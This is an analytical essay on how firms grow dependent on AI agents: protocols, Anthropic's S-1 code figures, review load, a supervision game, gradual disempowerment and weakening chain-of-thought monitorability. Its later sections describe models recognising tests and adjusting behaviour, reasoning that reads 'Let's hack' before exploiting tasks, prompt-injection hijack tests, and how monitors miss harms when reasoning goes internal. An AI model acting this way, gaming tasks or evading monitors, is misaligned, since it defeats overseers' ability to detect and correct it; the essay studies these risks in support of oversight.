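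Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects agents to each other over HTTP, the system that carries web pages. The payroll agent could send a job to an accounting firm's tax agent and get back a completed return, and neither firm would need to know which model the other used. Staufer and colleagues found that 20 of the 30 products supported MCP at the end of 2025, while six, all business platforms, supported A2A.

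Firms probably make more connections when connections are cheaper. Each one is useful, but it adds to what the firm would have to replace if it ever wanted to work without agents.

### Code that people have barely read

Anthropic sells AI agents and is also one of their heaviest users, and in October 2026 it had to describe its dependence on them to investors. Its S-1, the document a company files with the US regulator before selling shares to the public, reports that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026) reports that the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day between July and September as in 2024. Engineers increasingly direct and review Claude's work instead of writing the code themselves.

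If reviewing hours stay fixed while code grows 45-fold, each line gets one forty-fifth of the review time. For example, if an engineer in 2024 contributed 100 lines a day and someone spent an hour reviewing them, each line got 36 seconds. The same hour now has to cover 4,500 lines, which leaves 0.8 seconds for each, and reviewing them all at the old pace would take 45 hours a day.

Engineers who no longer type code can spend more time reading it, so review hours can increase. How much this helps depends on which figure for output is right. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, gave a much lower figure. It reported that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

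| Code per engineer | Time per line with one hour of review a day | Time per line with eight hours of review a day |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 level | 36 seconds | 288 seconds |
| 8 times as much | 4.5 seconds | 36 seconds |
| 45 times as much | 0.8 seconds | 6.4 seconds |

Engineers who did nothing but review could still read as carefully as before at eight times the output, but nowhere near as carefully at 45 times.

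The two multiples may not measure the same thing, and the filing doesn't define a "contribution". Its 45-fold increase and Claude's share of "over 90%" are hard to reconcile if both count lines of code. Ten percent of 45 is 4.5, so people could still be writing more than four times as much code by hand as each engineer contributed in 2024, which is hard to believe of staff who mostly direct and review. Claude's share would have to be about 98% for the handwritten part to be no larger than the 2024 total. The share may be that high, or the company may have counted different things. Anthropic also warned in June that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity, and much of the new code may be tests and routine changes that need less careful reading. Still, the figures would have to be very wrong for the review problem to disappear.

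Anthropic has automated part of its code review. A Claude reviewer reads each proposed change before it can merge. In a retrospective test, it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's claude.ai website. Good engineers had missed those bugs, so the reviewer is a useful extra check, but it may share some blind spots with the Claude model that wrote the code.

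Automated review is common at other organisations too. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compared agent-written and human-written pull requests in the same projects. About 71% of the agent-written ones had a recorded review, and of those, 58% had only agents as reviewers. A person therefore visibly reviewed about 30% of agent-written pull requests, though people may have read more of them without leaving a comment. Agents were also the only reviewers for 53% of the human-written pull requests that had a recorded review. People's comments differed more between the two groups. About a quarter of their comments on agent-written code were instructions to an agent, compared with 2% on human-written code.

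One response is to stop asking people to review code. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that having agents write and humans review is a dead end, because the queue grows with every gain in output until review becomes a formality, and that agents can do every part of the job at least as well as people. The argument about queues is convincing, but the claim about agents' abilities has less support. Ferdous (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, found that 12 of 13 automated reviewers produced a lot of unhelpful comments, and that pull requests reviewed only by them were merged 45% of the time, compared with 68% for those reviewed only by people. The gap in merge rates proves little by itself, because projects may assign people to the more promising changes. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) takes a middle position, in which the amount of checking depends on how much damage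 a change could do.

Code written by agents may be good even if nobody reads it. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that in popular projects, agents' pull requests contained warning signs of security problems no more often than people's did, and needed no more follow-up work per line. The people directing the agents may have given them easier tasks, but the findings are still evidence against the idea that unread code is usually bad.

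A firm can become dependent on agents even when their code is good, if nobody there understands it. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) uses the term "comprehension debt" for when a team accepts working code before anyone can explain it or change it safely, and plans to understand it later. When something then breaks, some teams give the repair to an agent as well. One developer said, "people cannot understand the code, so we let AI inspect it". The team then understands even less of its system than before, even though the agent has fixed the bug and the tests pass.

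*From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) acknowledges that no single programmer ever understood the whole of a large system. A team needs enough shared understanding to make changes safely, and people used to build much of it by asking one another for help. An Anthropic employee quoted in June said that asking Claude is faster, but regretted that each request is "a lost bid for human collaboration". Another said that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". These are anecdotes from a company that uses agents extremely heavily. Empirical studies of how well developers understand particular pieces of software are still rare, according to *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026).

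A company that gave up agents could have a huge amount of code to catch up on. At 45 times the 2024 rate, an engineer contributes in three months what would once have taken more than 11 years. Reading code is quicker than writing it, and the company wouldn't need to keep all of it, but it would need people who could maintain whatever it kept.

### Work that assumes the agent is there

Suppose a payroll firm has one agent that updates the salary table, a second that uses the table to prepare tax filings, and a third that uses it to answer employees' questions about their pay. Switching off the first agent leaves the other two with out-of-date figures. Giving the first agent a new model can change the data the other two use, even though nobody has modified those agents. The firm can easily miss these effects if its records describe only the agent that changed.

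Anthropic uses Claude to help develop the next Claude. According to the filing, Claude already takes part in experiments, generates and processes training data, runs automated evaluations and safety audits, and writes and reviews code. The company calls this "closing the loop". If it switched Claude off internally, it would lose much of its ability to build Claude's successor and some of its ability to check it. People could take over the audits, but they could probably do far fewer.

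People's jobs change as agents take over parts of their work. One Anthropic employee said in June that they had written no code themselves for about five months. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes to reduce one class of errors, work that the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. A company that gets used to working this way will plan projects that its staff could never complete without the agent. Removing the agent would then mean hiring more people and cancelling those projects. Some staff may also be out of practice at the work they would have to take back.

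Most organisations are probably much less dependent than Anthropic. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, reports that 11,900 customers spend more than $100,000, but that business users who don't use Claude for coding average under $75 a month. Spending is a poor measure of how hard it would be to stop using an agent, since a cheap agent that runs payroll matters more than an expensive one that drafts advertisements. Still, an average under $75 a month doesn't suggest that many offices have reorganised around an agent yet.

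### Being able to stop and wanting to

One command still shuts down the payroll firm's agent. What has changed is how sure someone has to be before using it.

Suppose an engineer suspects that the agent is miscalculating salaries, which would do 600,000 worth of harm if it were left running. In the first months, pausing the agent for two days to check costs 6,000, so a pause is worthwhile if the chance of an error is above 1%. After a year and a half, the same pause delays a release, stops two other agents and costs 120,000, so it is worthwhile only if the chance is above 20%. The engineer will now be right to ignore suspicions that would once have justified a pause, even though some of them will be correct.

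The pressure is likely to be even greater than this calculation suggests, because people notice the time lost to a needless pause but not the harm that a justified one prevented.

Sienicki and Sienicki point out that delegation alone doesn't disempower people, because they may keep the right to decide, the option of a replacement, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The payroll firm still has the right to decide but has lost most of its replacement options, so it will seldom want to use that right.

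Badly designed controls make agents even harder to stop. Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop the agent in 20 of the 30 products, and no documented stop option in four that act autonomously. On some business platforms, a customer who is worried about one agent can only stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment.

For Anthropic, the pressure comes from its business plan. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz takes the filing to mean that closing the loop is the core of that plan, and that the company will lose to its rivals without it. A company that believes this about itself can keep every technical means of stopping its agents and still need an extraordinary reason to use them.

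### How the internet got stuck with insecure routing

The internet's thousands of separate networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to tell each other which addresses they can reach. BGP has no built-in way to check these announcements, so any network can claim to have a route to any other. In 2008, a Pakistani internet provider trying to block YouTube within the country accidentally sent out routing information that took YouTube down worldwide. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses this case to warn about agents, because networks have been slow to adopt a verifiable version of BGP even though the danger is well known.

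The delay persists because each network can sensibly wait for the others to move first. A network that abandoned the common protocol would lose traffic, and one that adopts a more secure version gains little until enough others do the same, because its neighbours can go on passing along false routes. In the terms of Arthur's model, the better option also has increasing returns, but it started far behind.

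Agent protocols could become hard to change in the same way. If thousands of firms connect their agents through a protocol that doesn't show who is responsible for a request, a firm that insists on knowing will have fewer partners. The comparison has limits, because a few companies make most of the important agents and could update them together far more easily than thousands of network operators could. But those companies don't control all the services their agents connect to.

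### Oversight could become built in too

Chan and colleagues propose building what they call agent infrastructure, meaning shared systems outside the agent that affect how it deals with the world. Several parts of their proposal concern oversight:

- identity binding, which links an agent's actions to a person or company that can answer for them, as a number plate does for a car;
- certification, which lets others verify claims about an agent, such as which tools it can use and how much autonomy it has;
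- agent IDs, which identify each running copy of an agent and carry information such as its certificates;
- oversight layers, which let a person or an automated system step in when an agent does something suspicious;
- rollbacks, which undo an agent's actions.

The network effects that preserve a bad protocol should also preserve a good one. If banks accepted payment instructions only from agents with a valid ID, the payroll firm's head of engineering could not drop the ID without losing the agent's ability to make payments. Certificates could also prevent a new model from inheriting the old one's access. If a certificate covered only one model, switching to a stronger model would invalidate it, and the new model would have no access to the bank until somebody had assessed it.

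Chan and colleagues note that an agent ID is useful only if other parties recognise it, whereas an oversight layer or a rollback system helps the first firm that installs it. This reliance on other parties makes IDs hard to introduce, but it would also make them hard to abandon later. A firm can remove its own oversight layer whenever it becomes a nuisance, so the protections that are easiest to introduce are probably also the easiest to lose.

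AI companies may hesitate to let users restrict activities that make the company money, and online shops may resist rollbacks, which make sales less certain. Easy rollbacks could also make developers and users careless about oversight, since somebody else would bear part of the loss from a mistake.

Few products had much of this infrastructure at the end of 2025, according to Staufer and colleagues' survey.

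| Documented feature | Products out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Support for MCP | 20 |
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| Detailed records of the agent's actions, with its reasoning visible | 10 |
| A sandbox or similar isolation | 9 |
| Stable identification that websites can verify | 7 |
| Cryptographic signatures on the agent's web requests | 1 |

Stop controls were as common as MCP support, so vendors were building in some oversight as well as connections. Identification was much less common. Six products presented themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser, and 21 had no documented practice of telling people by default that they were AI. The survey found no public information for 135 of 240 safety entries. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) had already found plenty of information about what agents could do and little about how developers managed the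 risks.

These counts cover only what companies had published, because the researchers didn't test the products. Some products may have safeguards that their makers never documented. The figures are also nearly a year old, and the industry changes quickly.

Attribution is weak in software development too. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) studied changes to the files that configure servers and networks. It identified 27,842 pull requests from undisclosed ("silent") agents and 10,779 from disclosed ones, so 72% of the agents' pull requests were unlabelled. Within the same projects, after adjusting for the size and type of change, disclosed agents' pull requests were about 10 percentage points less likely to be merged than people's, while silent agents' were only four points less likely. Disclosure may not have caused the difference, but a developer who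 noticed it would have a reason to leave the label off. Voluntary attribution is unlikely to spread far if developers who disclose their agents get worse results.

### Leaving a vendor and leaving agents

Interchangeable models and common protocols are supposed to prevent lock-in. If every agent can use MCP, a customer can switch vendors without rebuilding its connections. Nine of the 30 products let users choose between different companies' models, which Staufer and colleagues think may reduce the risk of lock-in.

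If researchers discovered that one model was sabotaging code, a customer that could switch models the same day would be much safer than one that couldn't. Competition might also reward vendors that offer better controls.

Models are less interchangeable than their connectors. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, the odds that a project later reversed an agent's change ranged from half the baseline for the best agent to 1.31 times the baseline for the worst. Nearly all the products in the survey relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so if all three shared a weakness, most customers would have no better alternative. However, relying on so few models lets evaluators concentrate their effort.

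The larger limitation is that switching vendors replaces one agent with another. In Arthur's terms, unreviewed operation keeps the same lead over reviewed operation. Common protocols may even extend that lead, because a firm that doesn't fear vendor lock-in has less reason to hold back from giving agents more work.

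## Why competing firms reduce supervision

A firm that wants to supervise its agents and has the staff to do so may still reduce supervision because its competitors have reduced theirs. Economists study such situations as games, in which each firm's earnings depend on its competitors' choices as well as its own.

### A game with two firms

Suppose the payroll firm has one rival, and each decides whether people will review its agent's work. If both supervise, each earns 10 million a year. If only one stops, it releases features sooner and wins some of the other's customers, so it earns 12 million and the other earns 7 million. If both stop, neither wins customers from the other, but both have more mistakes to fix, and each earns 8 million.

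| Rival's choice | Payroll firm supervises | Payroll firm stops | Payroll firm stops and pays a charge of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervises | 10 | 12 | 9 |
| Stops | 7 | 8 | 5 |

Without a charge, the payroll firm earns more if it stops supervising, whether or not its rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both stop and earn 8 million each, although each would have earned 10 million if both had kept supervising. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If the firms promised each other to keep supervising, each would still earn more by breaking the promise.

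Now suppose that a firm must pay 3 million a year if it runs an agent unsupervised, perhaps because the law makes it liable for the harm. Each firm then earns more by supervising, whatever the other does, so both supervise and neither pays the charge. Each earns 2 million more than it would have without the charge, so both have a reason to support it.

A charge below 2 million would not be enough to keep both firms supervising. At 1.5 million, a firm whose rival supervises still does better by stopping (10.5 million against 10 million), but a firm whose rival has stopped does better by supervising (7 million against 6.5 million), so only one of them would stop.

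The charge also works less well if it comes late. Suppose both firms have already stopped, restoring review costs each of them 5 million, and both plan two years ahead. With a charge of 3 million, the first firm to restore review would earn 7 million a year instead of 5 million. It would gain 4 million over two years, which doesn't cover the cost of restoring review. The charge would have to exceed 3.5 million to bring one firm back and 4.5 million to bring back both. Arthur found the same pattern with subsidies.

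### What the game leaves out

Real firms compete for years, which can make cooperation profitable. Suppose each firm supervises for as long as the other does, and stops for good if the other stops. A firm that stops first gains 2 million in the first year but loses 2 million in every later year, so it is worse off overall from the third year on. Cooperation lasts only if firms can tell whether their rivals are supervising. If the rival took three years to notice, the first firm would gain 6 million before losing anything. Outsiders can seldom see whether a person read a change before it went live, and in a market with 50 firms, at least one is likely to stop supervising.

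The table also leaves out the options between full supervision and none. A firm can stop approving each command but still test the finished work, or it can replace permission prompts with an automated check such as Anthropic's classifier, which may be cheaper and more reliable.

The most important figure in the table is the 8 million for both firms stopping review. If agents were so productive without review that both firms would earn 11 million, the firms would be right to stop, and there would be no dilemma. The public might still be worse off, because the table counts only the firms' earnings, not any harm to their customers' employees.

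Firms have to guess how much they would gain by stopping human review, and a firm that hasn't yet had a disaster can easily overestimate it. On the other hand, some customers, such as banks, may pay extra for reviewed work.

### How much firms gain by dropping approval

Anthropic reports that Teams and Enterprise users who adopt auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests. Anthropic sells the product, and it doesn't explain how it made the comparison or whether it adjusted for differences between users.

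Differences between the engineers who use auto mode and those who don't could explain the entire gap in output. Imagine a company in which half the engineers ship ten pull requests a week and the other half ship eight. If the faster half switches to auto mode and nobody's output changes, auto mode users will ship 25% more than the rest. People who are already good at working with agents are probably quicker to try a setting that lets agents run for longer. Pull requests are also an imperfect measure of output, because engineers can split the same work into more of them.

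Whether a firm gains by dropping review without competitive pressure depends on the size of the true effect. In the earlier example, human review prevented 3 million a year in harm at the payroll firm. If the firm spends 20 million a year on engineers, 25% more output is worth roughly 5 million, so it would gain by dropping review even if it had no competitors. If the true effect is 5%, the extra output is worth only 1 million, and the firm should keep reviewing unless competition forces it to stop.

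A better study would assign teams to auto mode at random, follow them for several months, and count the faults that reached customers as well as the pull requests. *Not All Agents Are Equal* doesn't settle the question because it compared agents' code with people's code, rather than reviewed work with unreviewed work.

The companies that Anthropic presents as examples have mostly moved human review to a later stage. At Adobe, agents build and check pricing pages for more than 90 countries, and engineers review the finished pull requests. Gusto adopted auto mode because its engineers were bypassing all permission checks to avoid the prompts. Since mid-May, auto mode's classifier has blocked at least one action in about 10% of Gusto's sessions. Auto mode added a check for engineers who had been working without any, so at Gusto the wish to work faster led to more supervision of some agents.

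### Firms' own reasons to keep control

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) predict that market forces will be the main thing keeping people in control, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. They expect companies to be constantly tempted to let AI do larger tasks from start to finish. This makes the work harder to follow and correct, and they think the resulting risks will discourage companies from going too far.

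They think requiring human approval of every action usually leads to rubber-stamping or to losing out to a less safe competitor, much as the game predicts. They have more faith in auditing, monitoring, circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a safety threshold, and giving each system only the access it needs. These methods cost less per action, so they put a firm at less of a disadvantage against its rivals.

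Some of Anthropic's experience supports the view that firms have reason to supervise their agents even when no law requires it. The company reports that its classifier stopped Claude from deleting jobs that were training models on hundreds of GPUs, and from publishing an internal report on a public website after an upload failed. Those mistakes would have hurt Anthropic itself, so it had good reason to pay for a check.

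Vendors also compete on safety. Anthropic stopped charging most Claude Code users for the extra computing the classifier needs. It also paid Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, to test whether hostile instructions hidden in web pages and files could hijack agents. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, whereas 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under Codex's automated reviewer. Anthropic commissioned the test, and OpenAI has since updated its reviewer, so the result is a poor guide to which product is safer now. But Anthropic probably would not have published the comparison unless it thought customers cared about safety.

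Narayanan and Kapoor accept that companies have often raced to cut safety. Their examples include American garment factories, meatpackers, steamboats and mines. They argue that these races happened because companies could push the costs of poor safety onto others, and ended when regulation made them bear those costs. The charge of 3 million has this effect in the game.

Narayanan and Kapoor give self-driving cars as a recent example, and believe that differences in safety helped cause the differences in the companies' success. Waymo deployed its cars cautiously and now leads the industry on safety. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notorious for its lax safety culture.

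That is plausible, but the sample is tiny, and self-driving car companies have more reason to be cautious than firms using office agents. Crashes are public, and a regulator can take a company's cars off the road. If an agent underpays someone by 40 a month, the employee may not notice for a year, and the payroll firm needs no licence to keep the agent running. The case is therefore better evidence for combining market pressure with regulation than for market pressure alone.

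The market also punishes frequent mistakes much more reliably than rare ones. A firm whose agent gets salaries wrong every month will soon lose customers and restore some checks, but one whose agent has a small chance of wiping every record may look better run than its cautious rivals for ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge related exceptions. A company could be so large that its failure hurts everyone before the market can punish it, or AI's competitive benefits could be so great that the usual pattern doesn't hold. They also exclude military AI from their analysis.

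### When institutions no longer need people

Regulators will impose a charge only if someone gives them a reason to, and Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that people could lose the power to influence them. This process, which they call gradual disempowerment, could happen without a sudden jump in AI capabilities or an AI that tries to seize control.

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that people influence large institutions in two ways. They do so explicitly, such as by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because institutions need people to function. For example, a government that depends on workers' taxes, and on soldiers and clerks to carry out its orders, has to keep enough of them willing to cooperate. If AI does the work and AI companies pay most of the taxes, the government loses much less by ignoring its citizens.

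The same could happen in the economy and in culture. Companies that don't need employees have less reason to treat them well, and AI systems that produce most of what people read and watch can influence what they want. AI may also worsen existing problems by pursuing an institution's goals more effectively. For example, a social media company that already puts attention ahead of its users' wellbeing could become much better at capturing attention.

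Kulveit and colleagues think these changes could reinforce one another. A company that earns its money from agents can lobby for looser rules and pay for media that make handing decisions to AI seem normal. Voters who see it as normal will object less when the rules change, and looser rules let the company automate more. They argue that the resulting loss of human influence could become effectively irreversible.

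Parts of this argument already apply to today's agents and don't depend on stronger models. Firms have competitive reasons to hand work over to agents, and the amount of agent work is growing faster than the number of people who can check it. AI-written text and recommendation systems also already influence culture, though people still produce and choose much of what they read.

The claim that the loss of human oversight is irreversible assumes that institutions can do without people, because people whose work is still needed can strike, resign or refuse to cooperate. That assumption is about AI systems far more capable than today's. Current agents are weaker at judgement than at execution, and most offices have not reorganised around them. No government can yet run on taxes from AI companies while most of its citizens are out of work.

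*Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped at today's level, institutions would still need people and the implicit pressure would remain. Progress has not stopped so far, but the argument depends on it continuing for a good while.

### Objections and replies

Many critics accept that most people could lose influence but doubt that everyone would. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the most detailed response, argues that even if people stop earning wages, some will still own the companies and the computers. These owners would receive the income, and AI could invest it for them. If AI systems somehow earned money of their own, governments could tax it at more than 50%. The most likely result would be extreme concentration of power among a few people. The essay offers one person's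 guess that all humans losing power, despite AI that reliably does what its makers intend, is about a tenth as likely as such concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

Kulveit replied that ownership and taxation both depend on a state that enforces them. People would therefore rely on the state more just as it needed them less. A legal title can also outlast the power it once carried. Britain still collects taxes in the King's name, but he has almost no say in how much it collects or how it spends the money.

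Another reader objected that English kings didn't lose their power quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, James II was deposed, and later kings gave way partly because they knew this. To this reader, the history looked closer to a violent takeover followed by surrender than to gradual disempowerment. The objection is right about how kings lost power, but the example still shows that ownership on paper is weak evidence of control.

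A second group of objections is political. In the discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* on the web forum LessWrong, one critic asked why a politician couldn't win an election by promising to stop feeding AI projects while people starved. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* adds that only a few governments and AI companies would have to cooperate, and that cooperation is easier because they deal with one another repeatedly, as in the repeated version of the two-firm game.

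One of Kulveit's co-authors argued that much of the harm would come from competition rather than from any single bad decision. A chief executive who sees their company doing harm can shut down a department but cannot stop rivals from doing the same harm. Another argument was that even leaders who want to cooperate must agree on how to divide the gains, and no division is obviously fair. Some leaders might also accept their AI taking over later in exchange for a century of wealth and power.

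These replies describe how cooperation could fail, but they don't establish that it will. Governments ended the races to cut safety in meatpacking and mining when both governments and companies still depended on workers. Those cases therefore don't show whether voters would succeed without the leverage this dependence gave them.

Third, the critics argue that AI would prevent the problem if it reliably followed people's wishes. Leaders could ask a truthful assistant whether their decisions were leading to disaster, and change course if it said yes. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* goes further and argues that handing decisions to such systems could be good, since people are often selfish and incompetent.

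Kulveit asks whose wishes the AI would follow. If a government's AI serves the state as an institution, officials may end up approving whatever it proposes. If it serves the president personally, a republic could become a dictatorship. The same problem arises on a smaller scale at the payroll firm, whose agent could do exactly what the firm wants while the people whose salaries it calculates have no say. The critics answer that officials would see their own loss of power coming and change the AI's goals. Officials seem likely to do this if the loss is obvious, but less likely to if each step makes their work easier.

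The objection most relevant to path dependence is that people can respond later. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that they will understand a gradual process better as it develops and will have powerful AI to help them respond, so it is less urgent than a sudden takeover, which might leave no chance to respond. This argument is sound if responding later costs about the same as responding now. In the two-firm game, responding later costs more. An early charge of 3 million keeps both firms supervising, but the same charge brings neither back once restoring review costs 5 million. The argument also assumes that people will still be able to see what their agents are doing.

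## Why AI systems may become harder to monitor

Responding to a problem later works only if someone notices it in time. That depends partly on whether the people watching are still paying attention, which they may not be, and partly on how much evidence is available to them. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation that tests leading models before release, calls the second factor monitorability. It means how far people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what the system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

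Much of people's ability to monitor AI agents today is a by-product of how models solve hard problems. Models write out their reasoning in English because this improves their performance, and it also lets people read what an agent plans to do. Later models may not write out their reasoning in this way.

### Why models reason in readable text

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., July 2025), by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many other organisations, was the first broad statement of this concern. It discussed the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts. A second AI system can read this text and flag anything suspicious. The text is often revealing; for example, models about to exploit a flaw in a task have written "Let's hack". OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reported that reading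 the reasoning can be far more effective than looking only at actions and outputs.

Korbak and colleagues argue that one reason models write out their reasoning is that they have to when a problem takes enough steps. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which pass information up through a stack of layers to produce each word. A transformer can get a result from the top of the stack back to the bottom only by writing it down and reading it again. As a simplified example, suppose each layer is one step of reasoning. A model with 100 layers can take 100 steps in a row before it must write something, so a problem that needs 1,000 steps in a row has to pass through the text at least nine times. People can usually understand this text because models learned to write from human language.

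Overseers can also monitor models' reasoning because models tend to write it out even when they don't need to. This propensity is a weaker basis for oversight than a need to write it out, because training can change it without making the model less capable.

Korbak and colleagues warn that an AI agent's written reasoning may omit some of the relevant reasoning, and that some harmful actions need little reasoning at all. For example, an agent that already has a payroll firm's database password doesn't need a long plan to delete the database.

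### The AI Security Institute's report

In May 2026, AISI published *Loss of Oversight*, a wider survey of what could go wrong. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues reviewed the literature and interviewed 25 experts from AI developers, government, non-profits and universities. They found that oversight depends on several features of current systems, all of which could change.

| Feature of current systems | Use for oversight | What could change it |
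|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in readable text | Following a complicated plan before it becomes action | Designs that do more of the reasoning internally |
| Memories and messages between agents in text | Finding out afterwards what an agent knew | Memories stored as numbers, or as changes to the model itself |
| Limited ability to recognise tests | Predicting behaviour in use from behaviour in tests | Models that can more often tell when someone is testing them |
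| Internal patterns that match human ideas | Searching inside a model for signs of trouble | Models that rely on concepts people don't have |

According to UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a summary of the report, leading models are already recognising tests more often and adjusting their behaviour. This makes a good test result weaker evidence of how a model will behave in deployment, even if the model does nothing wrong in either setting.

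The report identifies more than 20 ways oversight could weaken, and concludes that it probably will unless somebody intervenes. With so many pathways, the total risk can be high even if each one is unlikely. For example, if there were 20 independent pathways with a 10% chance each, the chance of at least one occurring would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The real pathways share causes and vary in severity, so this figure is only illustrative.

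AISI also says that existing methods largely work well on today's systems. Taylor (2026), in a personal introduction to *Loss of Oversight*, calls current oversight "Not great, not terrible" and suggests that overseers may be "playing on easy-mode today".

The experts disagreed about several factors that affect how severe the loss of oversight would be, including whether models will stop reasoning in text. In a latent reasoning architecture, a model passes numbers from one step of its reasoning to the next without turning them into words. If that design became dominant, people would lose one of their strongest sources of oversight, the model's written reasoning.

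Another disagreement was whether watching actions would be enough. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode already judges commands without seeing the agent's explanations, so unreadable reasoning would not directly affect it. But watching actions works best when the harm is obvious. A command that deletes every salary record is easy to recognise as harmful, while a small change to a tax formula could be a correction, a mistake or sabotage, and reading the agent's reasoning might be the only quick way to tell.

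Twenty-five interviews can't establish how likely any of this is, and people who work on oversight may worry about it more than most. Later measurements support the general direction. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in December that many of the features that make AI systems monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

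### Choices that developers make for performance

Korbak and colleagues had listed four kinds of development choice that could make reasoning less readable:

- scaling up reinforcement learning that rewards only correct results, which gives a model less reason to keep writing like a person;
- training the reasoning text directly, for example to make it shorter, which may make it a poorer record of how the model reached its decision;
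- training the final answers to please people, which can also change the reasoning, because the same parts of the model write both;
- adopting an architecture that can do more of the reasoning internally.

A developer could make any of these choices to get better answers or lower costs, without wanting less oversight.

OpenAI has since studied how such choices affect its own models. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026), published in November, assessed monitorability indirectly, by measuring how much a model can do without written reasoning and how far it can control what its reasoning text contains. Better prediction in pretraining and some changes of architecture improved the first ability, while reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase the second. Pachocki and colleagues call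 these measures imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. The fall in monitorability could be smaller than the measures suggest, because a model that can work without written reasoning may still produce it. The conclusion is more credible because it is unwelcome to OpenAI, which relies on reading its models' reasoning.

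The result about basic training is the hardest to avoid. In this stage, called pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word of a huge amount of text, and developers score it by its perplexity:

perplexity = 2^(−average of log₂ p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next. If it gave three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the average logarithm is −2 and the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing between four equally likely words each time. Lower is better. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence that models with lower perplexity can consistently do more without written reasoning. This is a correlation, but it matters for oversight whichever way the cause runs, since every developer is trying to lower perplexity anyway.

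If better models simply need less written reasoning, highly capable models would write out less of their reasoning regardless of the order of events, which would weaken the path-dependence claim. Early choices matter only where developers could have reached similar performance with more readable reasoning.

The choice of model architecture may be path dependent. Developers build tools, training methods and later models around a design that works, so switching to another probably becomes more expensive with each generation. Latent reasoning, which takes place in a model's internal activations instead of in readable text, would be harder to monitor. Davies and Bearman (2026) note in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that it could be more efficient and more capable, which gives competing developers a reason to adopt it. They add that nobody has confirmed its use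 in any leading model.

A looped transformer is a smaller step in the same direction. It sends information through the same layers several times before writing each word. If the 100-layer model in the earlier example looped four times, it could take 400 steps between words, and the 1,000-step problem would need to pass through the text only twice. The press has reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra works this way, though OpenAI hasn't categorically confirmed it.

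The evidence against looped designs is weaker than this arithmetic suggests. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) compared looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth and found no sign that the looped ones were systematically harder to monitor. Within one family of models, extra loops did reduce monitorability in some conditions. The study was limited to small open models, the main ones with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the largest systems. But they are a reason not to attribute Astra's lower monitorability to its reported architecture when greater capability could also explain it.

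Training data may be the clearest case of path dependence. When developers train a new model on text from an older one, the new model can pick up the older one's ways of writing, and developers may then train the next model on the new model's text. To undo the effect, a later developer would have to work out which data caused it and find a replacement. OpenAI's study supports the first step in this process, but how much the effect builds up over several generations is still unknown.

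### Safety arguments that outlive their evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to train or use. Pachocki and colleagues describe monitorability as a "core pillar" of OpenAI's safety cases, and say that the company has so far relied partly on chains of thought to achieve it. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) says such a case depends on the most advanced AI systems still resembling language models with readable reasoning, and on developers showing that a model can't cause a catastrophe without writing anything down. Both conditions get harder to meet as models do more of their reasoning internally.

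Suppose the payroll firm has a monitor that reads its agent's reasoning and actions. The monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions that the reasoning reveals in advance, and 40% of those it doesn't. The old model's reasoning reveals 80% of its harmful actions, so the monitor catches 80% overall (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40%). After the upgrade, the reasoning reveals only 30%, so the monitor catches 55% overall. The share it misses has more than doubled, from 20% to 45%, although the firm hasn't changed the monitor.

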